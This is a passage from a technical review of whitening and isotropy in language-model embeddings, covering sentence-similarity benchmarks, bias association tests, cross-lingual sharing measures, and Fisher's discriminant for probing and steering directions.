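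Weighting by frequency thus reduces the influence of frequent words on later comparisons. Yokoi and colleagues argue that this is good because rare words carry more information, and they confirm that less frequent words tend to have longer vectors after Zipfian whitening of GloVe. On a test of sentence similarity, GloVe scored 46 before whitening, 52 after ordinary whitening and 67 after Zipfian whitening.

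The weighting also changes how well isotropy predicts performance. Across a set of raw and processed word embeddings, the rank correlation with performance on that test was 0.00 for IsoScore and 0.90 for a frequency-weighted measure of how evenly the variance is spread. If the set includes embeddings processed with Zipfian whitening, part of the 0.90 correlation is built in, because those embeddings get a perfect score on the weighted measure by construction and also do well on the test.

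For hidden states, the usual procedure already weights words by frequency, because running text through a model produces a vector for every occurrence of a word. When Yokoi and colleagues reweighted BERT's hidden states so that every word type counted equally, whitening lowered the similarity score instead of raising it slightly, as ordinary whitening did.

Phi-2's mean direction differs between prose and code, so centring code with the mean from prose leaves an offset. Each layer also has its own mean and covariance, so each needs its own whitening matrix.

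Even a few unusual tokens can determine how much whitening rescales a direction. If the first token of each thousand-token sequence has a massive activation of 2,500 in one coordinate, and the other tokens have a standard deviation of 0.5 there, the coordinate's standard deviation over all tokens is about 79. Whitening with the first tokens in the sample divides the coordinate by 79, which leaves the ordinary tokens with a standard deviation of 0.006 and in effect deletes the coordinate for them. Without the first tokens, whitening divides by 0.5, and the coordinate counts as much as any other.

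### The argument that coordinates are arbitrary

There is a more radical case for whitening, which holds that the raw geometry means nothing in the first place. Cain (2026) makes it in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*. Suppose a layer of a network computes Wh from a representation h, where W now stands for the layer's weights. For any invertible matrix D, one can replace h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹. The output stays the same, because

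(WD⁻¹)(Dh) = Wh.

But the cosine between two representations changes, since their dot product hᵀh′ becomes hᵀDᵀDh′. Two networks can therefore compute the same function but differ in which inputs they represent as similar. Cain concludes that cosines reflect a choice of coordinates rather than a property of the model.

Cain demonstrated this with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Inserting such a matrix D, and undoing it in the last layer, changed the output scores by at most 0.000015 and left every prediction the same. The average cosine between pairs of inputs changed by 0.13. Cain also compared each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change. The Jaccard index, which is the number of neighbours in both lists divided by the number in at least one, averaged 0.72. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the cosines changed by only 0.05 on average,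 but the Jaccard index was again 0.72.

Cain describes this as about 28% of nearest neighbours changing. The actual share is smaller, because every replaced neighbour adds an extra entry to the combined list. Two lists of ten that share k entries have a Jaccard index of k/(20 − k). An index of 0.72 therefore corresponds to about 8.4 shared neighbours, so about 16% of each list changed.

The size of the change depends mostly on the matrix that Cain chose. A pure rotation left the cosines in the CIFAR-10 network unchanged, while a matrix that stretched some directions 20 times as much as others changed the nearest neighbour for 37% of inputs. Whitening the digits network would distort it even more. Its covariance eigenvalues ran from 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening would stretch the direction with the least variance about 49 times as much as the direction with the most.

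Cain proposes whitening as a standard choice of coordinates, and there is a good reason for it. If h becomes Dh, the covariance becomes DΣDᵀ, and for centred vectors

(Dh)ᵀ(DΣDᵀ)⁻¹(Dh′) = hᵀΣ⁻¹h′.

So cosines after whitening are the same whichever coordinates the network happened to use.

But whitening isn't the only measure that doesn't depend on D. Another is the dot product of the next layer's outputs for the two inputs, (Wh)·(Wh′). It ignores any direction that doesn't affect those outputs, whereas whitening gives such a direction the same weight as the rest. So independence from the choice of coordinates doesn't show that whitening measures the right thing.

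### What transformers allow

Cain's argument requires the next operation on h to be linear. Cain acknowledges that normalisation layers and residual connections may restrict the choice of coordinates in transformers, and in fact they restrict it a great deal. In models such as Llama and Qwen, each layer first applies RMSNorm, which divides the hidden state by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The divisor is proportional to the length of the hidden state, and stretching the space changes the lengths of different vectors by different factors.

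Later weights can't undo the effect of whitening before RMSNorm, as three vectors show. Without gains, and with outputs scaled to length 1, RMSNorm turns (10, 0), (0, 1) and (10, 1) into (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.995, 0.0995). Dividing the first coordinate by 10 beforehand, as whitening did in the worked example, changes the third output to (0.71, 0.71) and leaves the other two unchanged. The only matrix that preserves those two is the identity, which can't restore the third.

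A rotation causes no such problem, because it preserves length. For any orthogonal matrix Q, normalising Qx gives the same result as normalising x and then applying Q. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) use this fact in *SliceGPT*, a method for making models smaller. They rotate the embeddings and everything that the layers write to the hidden state, and reverse the rotation wherever a layer or the unembedding reads from that state. They prove that the rotated network computes the same function as the original. Multiplying all the hidden states by the same positive number also leaves the function unchanged, because RMSNorm divides the number out, as Li and Shen (2026) point out in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*.

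Rotations and uniform scaling preserve every cosine and the ratios between the eigenvalues of the covariance, so the mean cosine and participation ratio of the hidden states are not arbitrary in the way Cain's argument suggests. Whitening, by contrast, gives coordinates in which the model could not run unless its normalisation were changed.

Older models such as GPT-2 and OPT use layer normalisation, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this subtraction singles out one direction, the all-ones vector, so not every rotation preserves the model's output. Ashkboos and colleagues solve this by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weights, which gives an equivalent model with RMSNorm.

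The learned gains are the other complication, because they act on individual coordinates. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, shows that if the gains stay where they are, the only orthogonal changes that leave the model's computation unchanged are reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs. This assumes that no two coordinates have the same gains throughout the network, which held in the five models Sweeney checked. Once the gains are moved into the next weight matrix, any rotation leaves the computation unchanged, so one can rotate a model until an outlier dimension is spread over many coordinates. The dominant direction keeps its share of the variance, but no single coordinate stands out. Even reordering affects claims about particular coordinates. When Sweeney relabelled a model's coordinates and converted its steering vectors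 to match, steering worked as before, but the old and new lists of the ten largest coordinates did not overlap.

Cain's argument does apply inside attention heads. Li and Shen show that multiplying a head's queries by any invertible matrix and its keys by the inverse transpose leaves every query-key dot product unchanged, though position encodings that act on the queries and keys can restrict the choice of matrix. A head's values and output weights can be transformed in a similar way. Cosines between keys or between value vectors therefore depend much more on arbitrary choices than cosines between hidden states do.

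Researchers also disagree about how to compare the representations of different networks. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), some want measures that ignore every invertible linear change, since the next linear layer could reverse it. Others object that when there are more dimensions than inputs, such measures treat all full-rank representations as equivalent, which is the simplex problem again. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) argues for ignoring only rotations and reflections. Rotating a linear model's inputs doesn't affect the course of gradient descent, but stretching them changes which directions the model learns first. On this view, the relative sizes of directions carry information about what was easy to use during training, even where the finished network could work without those size differences.

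None of this makes the raw cosine a good measure of similarity. RMSNorm only determines how the model measures length. Each layer then multiplies the normalized hidden state by its own weights, which can remove a dominant direction or amplify a small one.

In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos and colleagues rotate the hidden states onto their principal components and delete the components with the least variance. Removing up to 25% of the parameters this way left LLaMA-2 70B and OPT 66B with 99% of their performance on standard tasks, and Phi-2 with 90%. On average, these models can do without many of the low-variance directions that whitening magnifies most, though Phi-2's larger loss suggests that some of them still matter.

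## Comparing texts, words and languages by similarity

Whitening changes cosines, distances and nearest neighbours, but it removes no information that a linear classifier could use. Whitening should therefore matter mainly when people compare vectors directly, for example to find similar texts, to test word vectors for social bias, or to measure how much of its representation a model shares between languages.

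### Sentence similarity

Comparing two sentences requires a single vector for each. This is usually a sentence embedding, the average of the hidden states of the sentence's tokens in one or more layers. Benchmarks of semantic textual similarity (STS) contain pairs of sentences that people have rated for similarity from 0 to 5. A model's score is the rank correlation between these ratings and the cosines between the paired sentences' vectors, times 100.

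BERT did badly on this test. On STS-B, a standard benchmark, the average of its last-layer hidden states scored 47, while the average of GloVe's static word vectors scored 58. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, asked whether BERT's vectors lack information about meaning or whether the cosine fails to bring it out. They noted that training never compares two hidden states with each other. It compares the hidden state h for a context c with the vector w of a word x, and in a well-trained model the result is roughly

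h·w ≈ PMI(x, c) + log p(x) + a term that depends only on c.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often a word x and a context c occur together than chance would predict. Two contexts that go with the same words should therefore have similar hidden states. But log p(x) depends only on how common the word is, so frequency also affects the geometry. In BERT's embedding table, the vectors for the 100 most frequent words had an average length of 0.95, compared with 1.45 for the rarest group, and rare words lay further from their nearest neighbours. Li and colleagues argue that a sentence vector can land in the sparse regions around rare words, where similarity means little.

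Their remedy, BERT-flow, leaves BERT unchanged and trains an invertible network f that maps each sentence vector u to a point in a Gaussian cloud with mean zero and identity covariance. Training maximises

log p(u) = log N(f(u); 0, I) + log |det ∂f/∂u|.

The first term pulls the mapped vectors towards the origin, and the second keeps the network from squeezing them all into one point. BERT-flow therefore aims for isotropic position, as whitening does, but it can also use a nonlinear map to make the whole distribution Gaussian.

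Li and colleagues report that the large version of BERT gained an average of 8.16 points over seven benchmarks, and at most 12.70, when they fitted the flow to sentences from the benchmark in question (though not to the ratings). With the same procedure, the base version gained 5.9 points on average. It gained 1.7 points when they fitted the flow to sentences from other data sets.

Su and colleagues (2021) replaced the flow with plain whitening. A week later, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2021) published much the same idea in *WhiteningBERT*. The table shows their scores before and after whitening. The average covers seven benchmarks, including the two listed separately.

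| Model | Average | STS-B | SICK |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.0 → 67.8 | 59.1 → 68.7 | 63.8 → 60.3 |
| RoBERTa | 59.5 → 67.7 | 57.5 → 69.4 | 60.8 → 59.6 |
| DistilBERT | 64.1 → 68.3 | 61.5 → 70.4 | 63.8 → 58.3 |
| LaBSE | 71.6 → 71.7 | 72.6 → 73.3 | 68.4 → 63.3 |

Whitening, which takes a few lines of linear algebra, did about as well as BERT-flow, which requires training a network. Huang and colleagues compared their score of 67.8 for whitened BERT with that of a BERT-flow version fitted to text from outside the benchmarks, which averaged 65.4. The version fitted to the benchmarks' own sentences averaged 69.6, so BERT-flow may still be slightly better.

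Whitening lowered the scores of all four models on SICK, a benchmark of how related two sentences are, although Huang and colleagues call the improvement from whitening consistent. Whitening was also the smallest of their three improvements to BERT. Using only the special token at the start of the sentence gave an average score of 33.5. Averaging all the last-layer tokens raised it to 56.0, adding the first layer raised it to 63.0, and whitening added another 4.8 points.

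LaBSE gained almost nothing. Its vectors were already suited to comparison because its developers had trained it to place translations of the same sentence close together. Forooghi and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models. Whitening improved the STS scores of BERT and LLaMA, but not those of SimCSE, two models fine-tuned with the AnglE method, or OpenAI's embedding model. This fits Li and colleagues' explanation. The relative sizes of directions in BERT are a by-product of predicting words, so equalising them loses little that helps comparison. Training a model to compare sentences already adjusts those sizes so that the cosine works, and whitening undoes the adjustment.

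The text used to estimate the mean and covariance probably matters too. When Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) whitened BERT with statistics from Wikipedia text in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, its STS-B score fell from 63.3 to 57.8. Huang and colleagues had seen a rise of almost 10 points on the same benchmark. The two studies used different layers and may have used different versions of BERT, so the reference text is only one possible reason for the difference. But BERT-flow also lost most of its gain when Li and colleagues fitted it to other text.

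The choice of similarity measure can also reverse the result. The survey in *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) reports that BERT-flow did worse than plain averaged BERT vectors on one benchmark when researchers used Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity.

Most practical uses of sentence embeddings involve search, but a model can do well on STS and still retrieve poorly, as *Generative or Contrastive?* (2022) points out. There is some direct evidence that whitening helps retrieval. *Isotropic Representation Can Improve Dense Retrieval* (2022) applied both flows and whitening to search systems built on BERT, either to each token's vector or to one vector for the whole text. *Hierarchical Semantic Retrieval with Cobweb* (2025) describes a system that sorts documents into a tree. Whitening improved one of its search procedures with all three embedding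 models tested, on two data sets.

### Classification and clustering

Forooghi and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the sentence embeddings of eight models, using seven data sets such as film reviews and question types. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Dimensions | Before whitening | After whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 768 | 79.5 | 76.3 |
| SBERT | 768 | 81.7 | 77.6 |
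| SimCSE | 768 | 80.1 | 76.7 |
| AnglE-BERT | 768 | 79.5 | 77.0 |
| OpenAI embeddings | 1,536 | 84.5 | 77.3 |
| AnglE-LLaMA | 4,096 | 84.3 | 70.5 |
| LLaMA | 4,096 | 81.5 | 66.2 |
| LLaMA 2 | 4,096 | 81.4 | 66.4 |

Accuracy fell in 55 of the 56 combinations of model and data set, although the paper reports that it fell in every case. The exception was AnglE-BERT, which gained 0.14 points on one data set. Logistic regression, support vector machines and random forests led to the same conclusion.

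A linear classifier can compensate exactly for whitening, so lost information doesn't explain the drop in accuracy. One likely cause is that weight penalties or early stopping make training favour high-variance directions, and whitening removes that preference. The other is the small number of vectors, which seems to explain much of the collapse in the LLaMA models. LLaMA's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 60.8% on 3,777 product reviews, fewer than its 4,096 dimensions. With so few vectors, whitening should leave all the texts about equally far apart. On 10,002 sentences, accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 86.7%. On the smallest set, 1,513 sentence pairs, it ended at 66.8%, roughly what a classifier would score by calling every pair a paraphrase.

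The loss of 2.5 to 4 points in the 768-dimensional models is therefore a better guide to how much whitening itself reduces performance, though even this loss may come partly from poor covariance estimates.

Clustering algorithms group texts without labels, using only the distances or angles between their vectors. In *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?*, Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023) clustered five collections of documents by topic using vectors from BERT and RoBERTa. They compared the raw vectors with three ten-dimensional versions: ordinary PCA, PCA with whitening, and UMAP, a nonlinear method that tries to keep each point near its original neighbours. Whitening made the vectors more isotropic and improved the clusters. UMAP usually made them less isotropic than the raw vectors but improved the clusters even more. In one example, one transformation raised isotropy from 0.50 to 0.88 and cluster quality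 from 0.20 to 0.58, while another lowered isotropy to 0.13 and raised cluster quality to 0.73.

Across 80 combinations of model, layers, collection and transformation, the correlations between isotropy and cluster quality all lay between −0.15 and 0.07. These correlations are weaker evidence than the UMAP result. An offset shared by all the vectors strongly affects the measures of isotropy but not the Euclidean distances used by k-means, one of the two clustering algorithms. Some collections are also much harder to sort than others, and pooling them can hide a relationship that holds within each one.

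Whitening helped here, although it hurt classification. One reason may be that Ait-Saada and Nadif kept only the ten leading components and so left out the hundreds of weak, poorly estimated directions that full whitening scales up to the same variance as the leading ones.

Making a model more isotropic during fine-tuning is a different intervention, because it changes the model's own computation. Ding, Martinkus and colleagues (2022) tried three methods in *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers*. One penalises the cosines between output embeddings, another (spectrum control) forces the singular values of the output matrix towards a flatter curve, and the third adds a flow like BERT-flow's. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, and found a statistically significant improvement in only two of 100 comparisons, about as many as chance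 alone would produce at the 5% level.

In translation, the cosine penalty changed neither the quality nor the measured isotropy, so that experiment hardly tests whether isotropy helps. Spectrum control made the output matrix almost perfectly isotropic, but the translations got worse. BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, fell from 26.2 to 22.9 for English to Romanian and from 22.8 to 16.3 for German to English. On some GLUE tasks, models with spectrum control gave the same answer to every question. Forcing new singular values onto a trained matrix could cause this damage whether or not the target is isotropic. The experiments are good evidence against using these methods to improve a finished model, but they don't show that a model trained to be isotropic from the start would be worse.

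### Whether isotropy conflicts with clusters

Mickus and colleagues, in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, offer a mathematical reason for the mixed results. They measure clusters with the silhouette score. For each point, let "coh" be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and "sep" its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The silhouette is

(sep − coh) / max(sep, coh),

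which is close to 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and close to 0 for overlapping ones. To raise it, one has to increase the distances between clusters and shrink the distances within them. Isotropy, they argue, requires all distances to grow, including those within clusters, so the two goals conflict unless every point has a label of its own. They add that a linear classifier does best when each class collapses to a single point, so classification conflicts with isotropy too.

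The weak step concerns isotropy. They start from the cosine between the vector of variances and (1, 1, …, 1), which rises and falls with IsoScore:

cosine = (λ₁ + … + λₙ) / (√n · √(λ₁² + … + λₙ²)).

The numerator is the total variance, which is proportional to the sum of all squared distances between points. Mickus and colleagues acknowledge that their argument ignores the denominator, but the denominator makes the formula a measure of evenness. If every vector doubles in length, the numerator and the denominator both quadruple and the cosine stays the same. Isotropy therefore requires equal variances, not large distances within clusters.

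So isotropic data can contain well-defined clusters, as in the earlier example of three clusters at the corners of a triangle. The same holds for n + 1 equal classes at the corners of a regular simplex in n dimensions. If each class collapses to a point, the silhouette and the IsoScore are both 1.

With only a few classes, though, moving the centres apart does make the variance less equal. How much this matters depends on how tight the clusters have to be. Suppose there are two equally large classes in 4,096 dimensions, each with a variance of 1 in every direction around its centre:

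| Distance between centres | Accuracy of the best linear classifier | Silhouette | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.9% | 0.002 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 100% | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| 157 | 100% | 0.5 | 0.0004 |

A linear classifier needs the classes to be separated along only one direction, which is possible even in an almost perfectly isotropic cloud. The silhouette score adds up distances over all 4,096 directions, so it is high only when the difference between classes outweighs all other variation. Two clusters that are tight by this measure are therefore incompatible with isotropy.

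Training can still push vectors that way. Mickus and colleagues used gradient descent to adjust the sentence or word vectors themselves to suit a linear classifier. In four tasks, the silhouette rose and IsoScore fell throughout training, with correlations between the two of −0.81 to −0.98. Experiments on eight GLUE tasks gave similar results. The loss keeps falling as the classes move apart, even after the classifier gets every example right, so training can continue past the case in the first row of the table. These experiments used only training data, and Mickus and colleagues suggest that enforcing isotropy might help a model generalise by keeping its vectors from becoming tied to one set of labels.

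Their account also suggests why similarity tasks differ from classification. STS requires a graded ranking, while classification does not need fine gradations within a class. Clusters make the cosine jump at their boundaries, so two sentences on either side of a boundary look less alike than they should. Clusters by language would similarly keep translations apart in a search across languages.

Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, tested reducing isotropy, the opposite of isotropy calibration. Their method, I-STAR, adds a penalty based on IsoScore to the fine-tuning loss and can lower or raise isotropy. Lowering it often improved results, and Mickus and colleagues describe the benefit as extending across many tasks.

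The score is hard to estimate because it has to be computed from small batches. With 700 vectors in 768 dimensions, a perfectly isotropic distribution would get an IsoScore of only about 0.48, because the estimated variances scatter widely. Rudman and Eickhoff therefore blend each batch's covariance with one estimated beforehand from 250,000 token vectors. Without this step, performance could drop by as much as 6%.

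IsoScore ignores the mean, so I-STAR acts on unequal variance, and its results don't bear on the common offset. I-STAR also pools the token vectors of all layers, so differences between layers count as variance. The result is consistent with fine-tuning benefiting from concentrating variance along the few directions that separate the classes. It doesn't show that the anisotropy already present after pretraining helps, since that anisotropy may lie along different directions.

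### Word associations and bias

Psychologists measure implicit associations by timing how fast people pair, say, flowers with pleasant words. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) does something similar with cosines. For a word w and two sets of attribute words A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words, it computes

s(w) = average cos(w, a) over A − average cos(w, b) over B.

It then compares two sets of target words, such as flowers and insects. The effect size d is the difference between the two sets' average values of s, divided by the standard deviation of s over all target words. A permutation test gives the significance.

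Ono and colleagues ran ten standard tests on seven models, with and without ZCA whitening. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance after whitening and 10 gained it. Significance changed on five of the ten tests for GPT-2, which had a mean cosine of 0.997, and on five for BERT. It changed on only one test for RoBERTa, despite a mean cosine of 0.954, and on three for word2vec, which had a mean cosine of 0.059. The table shows some of the results for GPT-2.

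| Test | Effect size | Significant |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments and weapons, pleasant and unpleasant | −0.87 → 1.05 | no → yes |
| Mental and physical disease, temporary and permanent | −0.01 → 1.55 | no → yes |
| Maths and arts, male and female | −0.58 → 0.69 | no → no |
| European- and African-American names, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.24 → 0.57 | yes → yes |

Ono and colleagues suggest that severe anisotropy compresses the cosines until real associations fall below the threshold of significance. A common offset can't do this. Suppose every word vector is a large shared vector of length m plus a small deviation at right angles to it. If w deviates by x and a by y, then

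cos(w, a) ≈ 1 − ‖x − y‖²/(2m²), and so s(w) ≈ x·(ȳ_A − ȳ_B)/m² + constant,

where ȳ_A and ȳ_B are the average deviations of the two attribute sets. The constant is the same for every target word and disappears when one compares the two target sets. The factor 1/m² disappears when one divides by the standard deviation. The offset makes all the cosines nearly equal, but it leaves the effect size and the permutation test almost untouched.

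Unequal variance does affect the test, because the effect size depends on where the target words fall along the direction ȳ_A − ȳ_B, and a few coordinates with very large variance can dominate that direction. This would explain why the mean cosine is a poor predictor of how many results change.

It is harder to say which version is right. The best evidence for whitening GPT-2 comes from a separate test, where whitening raised the correlation between the model's cosines and human ratings of word similarity from 0.26 to 0.62 on one benchmark and from 0.10 to 0.41 on another. The gains for RoBERTa and BERT were smaller, between 0.05 and 0.19. If cosines hardly reflect whether two words are similar, they are unlikely to capture subtler associations.

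Ono and colleagues also argue that because people reliably associate flowers with pleasant words and weapons with unpleasant ones, a model that shows no such association has probably been measured badly. Whitening restored these associations in four of the six tests on BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. But the same reasoning would count against whitening in other cases. The tests on European- and African-American names also correspond to well-established findings in people, and 8 of the 12 results that whitening removed came from these tests. In a version of RoBERTa fine-tuned with SimCSE, whitening reduced the effect for instruments and weapons from 1.47 to 0.15.

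The raw race results may partly reflect name frequency. If one group of names is rarer in the training text and a dominant direction encodes rarity, the groups' cosines with pleasant words could differ for reasons unrelated to attitudes. Repeating the tests with names matched for frequency would show whether this is so.

It would also help to try other reference texts and other values of the constant added to the variances, which nobody has yet done. The covariance came from Wikipedia sentences, while each test word was represented by an average over up to 20 contexts. Some tests compare groups of only six or eight words, so a result can cross the 5% threshold without a meaningful change in effect size. The most important check would be whether the raw or the whitened results predict what the model does, such as how it completes sentences about these groups. Ono and colleagues didn't test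 this, and they describe earlier evidence on whether such association scores predict behaviour as mixed. They recommend reporting the raw and whitened results side by side, which seems right for now.

### Sharing between languages

Cross-lingual transfer offers an outside check of this kind. If a model represents different languages in a shared way, then a skill it learns in English should carry over to the others. Holmström and colleagues fine-tuned their 21 models on English data for five tasks, tested them in up to nine other languages, and compared the average score with four measures of sharing:

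- The mixture score keeps the principal components that cover 98% of the variance and fits a Gaussian distribution to each language's tokens. It is the share of tokens that fit another language's distribution better than their own.
- Interlingual local overlap (ILO) looks at each token's five nearest neighbours in the full space and measures how often they come from other languages.
- Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the overall arrangement of parallel sentences in two languages.
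- Average neuron-wise correlation (ANC) correlates each coordinate's values on parallel sentences and averages the absolute correlations.

| Model | Mixture score | ILO | CKA | ANC | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
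| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Rank correlation with transfer, all 21 models | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.84 | – |

The mixture score is about the same for the multilingual XGLM-4.5B and the mostly English OPT-6.7B, although XGLM transfers much better. Every model with a high score had collapsed to two components at the layer in question. Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify a token's language at that layer. Probes given only the top components did no better than chance, so the 96 to 99% accuracy mentioned earlier came entirely from directions that the mixture score discards.

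If the plane held no information about language, each token's own language would fit best about one time in ten, because there are ten languages, and the mixture score would be about 0.9. Qwen3-8B scored 0.90 and SmolLM3-3B 0.89, so both are close to chance. If the plane's two components mostly separate first tokens with massive activations from all other tokens, as the earlier calculation suggests, there is no reason to expect them to distinguish French from Chinese.

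CKA fails for a related reason. Holmström and colleagues attribute its narrow range, 0.58 to 0.73, to the direction that all hidden states share. But CKA, as its name indicates, centres the data first, which removes a common offset. Its sensitivity to unequal variance is more likely to be the problem. In terms of principal components,

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢλ′ⱼrᵢⱼ² / (√Σλᵢ² · √Σλ′ⱼ²),

where λᵢ and λ′ⱼ are the variances in the two languages and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between component i in one language and component j in the other. If one component holds nearly all the variance, CKA is just the squared correlation between the top component of each language. That component could reflect something trivial. Averaging over a sentence divides a massive activation at the first token by the number of tokens, so the result depends on sentence length, and long sentences tend to have long translations.

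ANC uses the same sentence vectors as CKA. It standardises every coordinate, which removes the offset and keeps large coordinates from counting more than small ones. Its correlation with transfer is 0.84, which supports the idea that unequal variance makes CKA less reliable.

ILO needs no such correction, because a component that sets one token in a thousand apart has little influence on which of the other 999 are neighbours. Removing the offset by centring the hidden states also had little effect, changing ILO by only 0.003 on average.

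ILO was also the only measure that still predicted transfer when Holmström and colleagues compared models within the same family (p = 0.014, against 0.40 for ANC). The evidence covers only five families, and without OPT the correlation for ILO falls from 0.90 to 0.78. ILO and transfer may also correlate because better training data improve both. Still, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 transferred best, so the collapse to two components doesn't seem to prevent sharing.

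A single coordinate can mislead in the same way. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, studied how six models represent negation when they translate. They took pairs of sentences that differ only in a word such as "not" and averaged the differences between the negative and positive sentences' hidden states to get one direction each for English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. They then compared the directions by cosine, with and without the largest coordinate.

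| Model | Largest coordinate's share of squared length | Average cosine between languages | Without that coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.2–52.7% | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 85.5–92.6% | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.9–93.2% | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.1–3.8% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0–1.3% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1–1.9% | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Without one coordinate out of thousands, all six models appear to share negation between languages to about the same degree. In the raw cosines, which include that coordinate, the larger Gemma models appear to share it almost completely and the smallest one much less. Centring wouldn't have corrected this, because taking the difference between two hidden states already cancels any common offset.

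A single coordinate can make languages look more alike or less alike than the rest of the vector does. In Gemma-3-4B, the coordinate makes up about 89% of the squared length in every language. If it has the same sign in every language, it contributes about 0.89 to the cosine, and the rest of the vector, which has a cosine of 0.64 on its own, adds 0.11 × 0.64, for a total of 0.96. In Gemma-3-1B, the coordinate's share ranges from almost nothing to half, so it makes the languages look less alike.

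Nguyen and colleagues also added these directions to the hidden states during translation, which inserted or removed a negation in most sentences. They then set the large coordinate to zero and rescaled the direction to its original length, which in Gemma-3-4B makes all the other coordinates about three times as large. This changed the success rate by less than one percentage point on average, and they conclude that the coordinate has no causal importance for negation. The negation effect clearly occurs without the large coordinate, but testing whether that coordinate contributes anything would require leaving the others at their original size.

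## Directions for probing and directions for steering

Many methods represent a concept, such as truthfulness or positive sentiment, as a single direction in the space of hidden states. A probe reads the concept by taking the dot product of each hidden state with that direction. Steering adds the direction to the hidden states to change what the model does. Researchers often use the same vector for both, but the covariance of the hidden states affects probing and steering differently.

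### Fisher's discriminant

Let μ₁ be the average hidden state for texts with the concept and μ₀ the average for texts without it. The mean difference is Δ = μ₁ − μ₀. The within-class covariance Σ_W is the average of the two classes' covariance matrices, weighted by class size.

A probe w gives each hidden state the score w·h. The average scores of the two classes differ by w·Δ, and the scores within a class have a standard deviation of √(wᵀΣ_W w). The separation, in standard deviations, is therefore

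d(w) = w·Δ / √(wᵀΣ_W w).

Whitening makes it easy to find the best w. Substituting w = Σ_W^(−1/2)u gives

d = u·(Σ_W^(−1/2)Δ) / ‖u‖,

which is largest when u points along Σ_W^(−1/2)Δ, the mean difference between the whitened classes. In the original coordinates, this is

w = Σ_W⁻¹Δ.

This covariance-adjusted direction is Fisher's discriminant, which Ronald Fisher published in 1936. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no score separates them better. Using the covariance of all the texts together gives the same direction, because that matrix differs from Σ_W only by a multiple of ΔΔᵀ.

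Suppose the within-class variances are 100 and 1 and the mean difference is (10, 1). Each coordinate alone separates the classes by one standard deviation. A probe along the mean difference depends almost entirely on the first coordinate and separates the classes by 1.01 standard deviations. Fisher's discriminant divides each coordinate's mean difference by its variance, which gives (10/100, 1/1) = (0.1, 1) and a separation of 1.41 standard deviations. The two directions are about 79 degrees apart.

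After whitening, the mean difference is (1, 1). Used as a probe, it gives the score (1, 1)·z = (0.1, 1)·h, which is Fisher's discriminant. Used as a displacement, it moves each whitened vector by (1, 1), which is a move of (10, 1) in the original space, the plain mean difference. In general, if z = Wh, a probe v on z corresponds to Wᵀv on h, while a displacement v of z corresponds to a displacement W⁻¹v of h. Wᵀv and W⁻¹v are equal when W is a rotation, but they generally differ under whitening because it stretches the space. So computing a mean-difference steering vector in whitened space and mapping it back correctly gives the same vector as computing it in the original space.

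Moving the probe's score from one class's average to the other's takes a step of length 1.99 along Fisher's discriminant, (0.1, 1), and 10.05 along the mean difference, (10, 1). Measured in within-class standard deviations, the order reverses, with 1.98 for the discriminant and 1.41 for the mean difference. The discriminant therefore gives the shortest step that changes the score by this amount, while the mean difference gives the smallest step relative to the variation within each class. A step along the discriminant barely changes the first coordinate, although the class means differ by 10 there.

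### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met the same problem when they used linear models to decode brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes the filter that extracts a signal from the pattern the signal produces in the data. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* explains that a decoder is a backward model, which goes from the data to their source, while a pattern belongs to a forward model, which goes from the source to the data.

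A decoder can put weight on a measurement that contains no signal. In a simple example from *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, one measurement is the signal minus some noise, and the other is only the noise. Their sum is exactly the signal, so the best decoder gives both a weight of 1, even though the second only cancels the noise in the first. According to *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, decoders often give weight to brain sources because they help cancel noise.

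To recover the pattern from a filter w, one multiplies it by the covariance of the data:

a = Σw.

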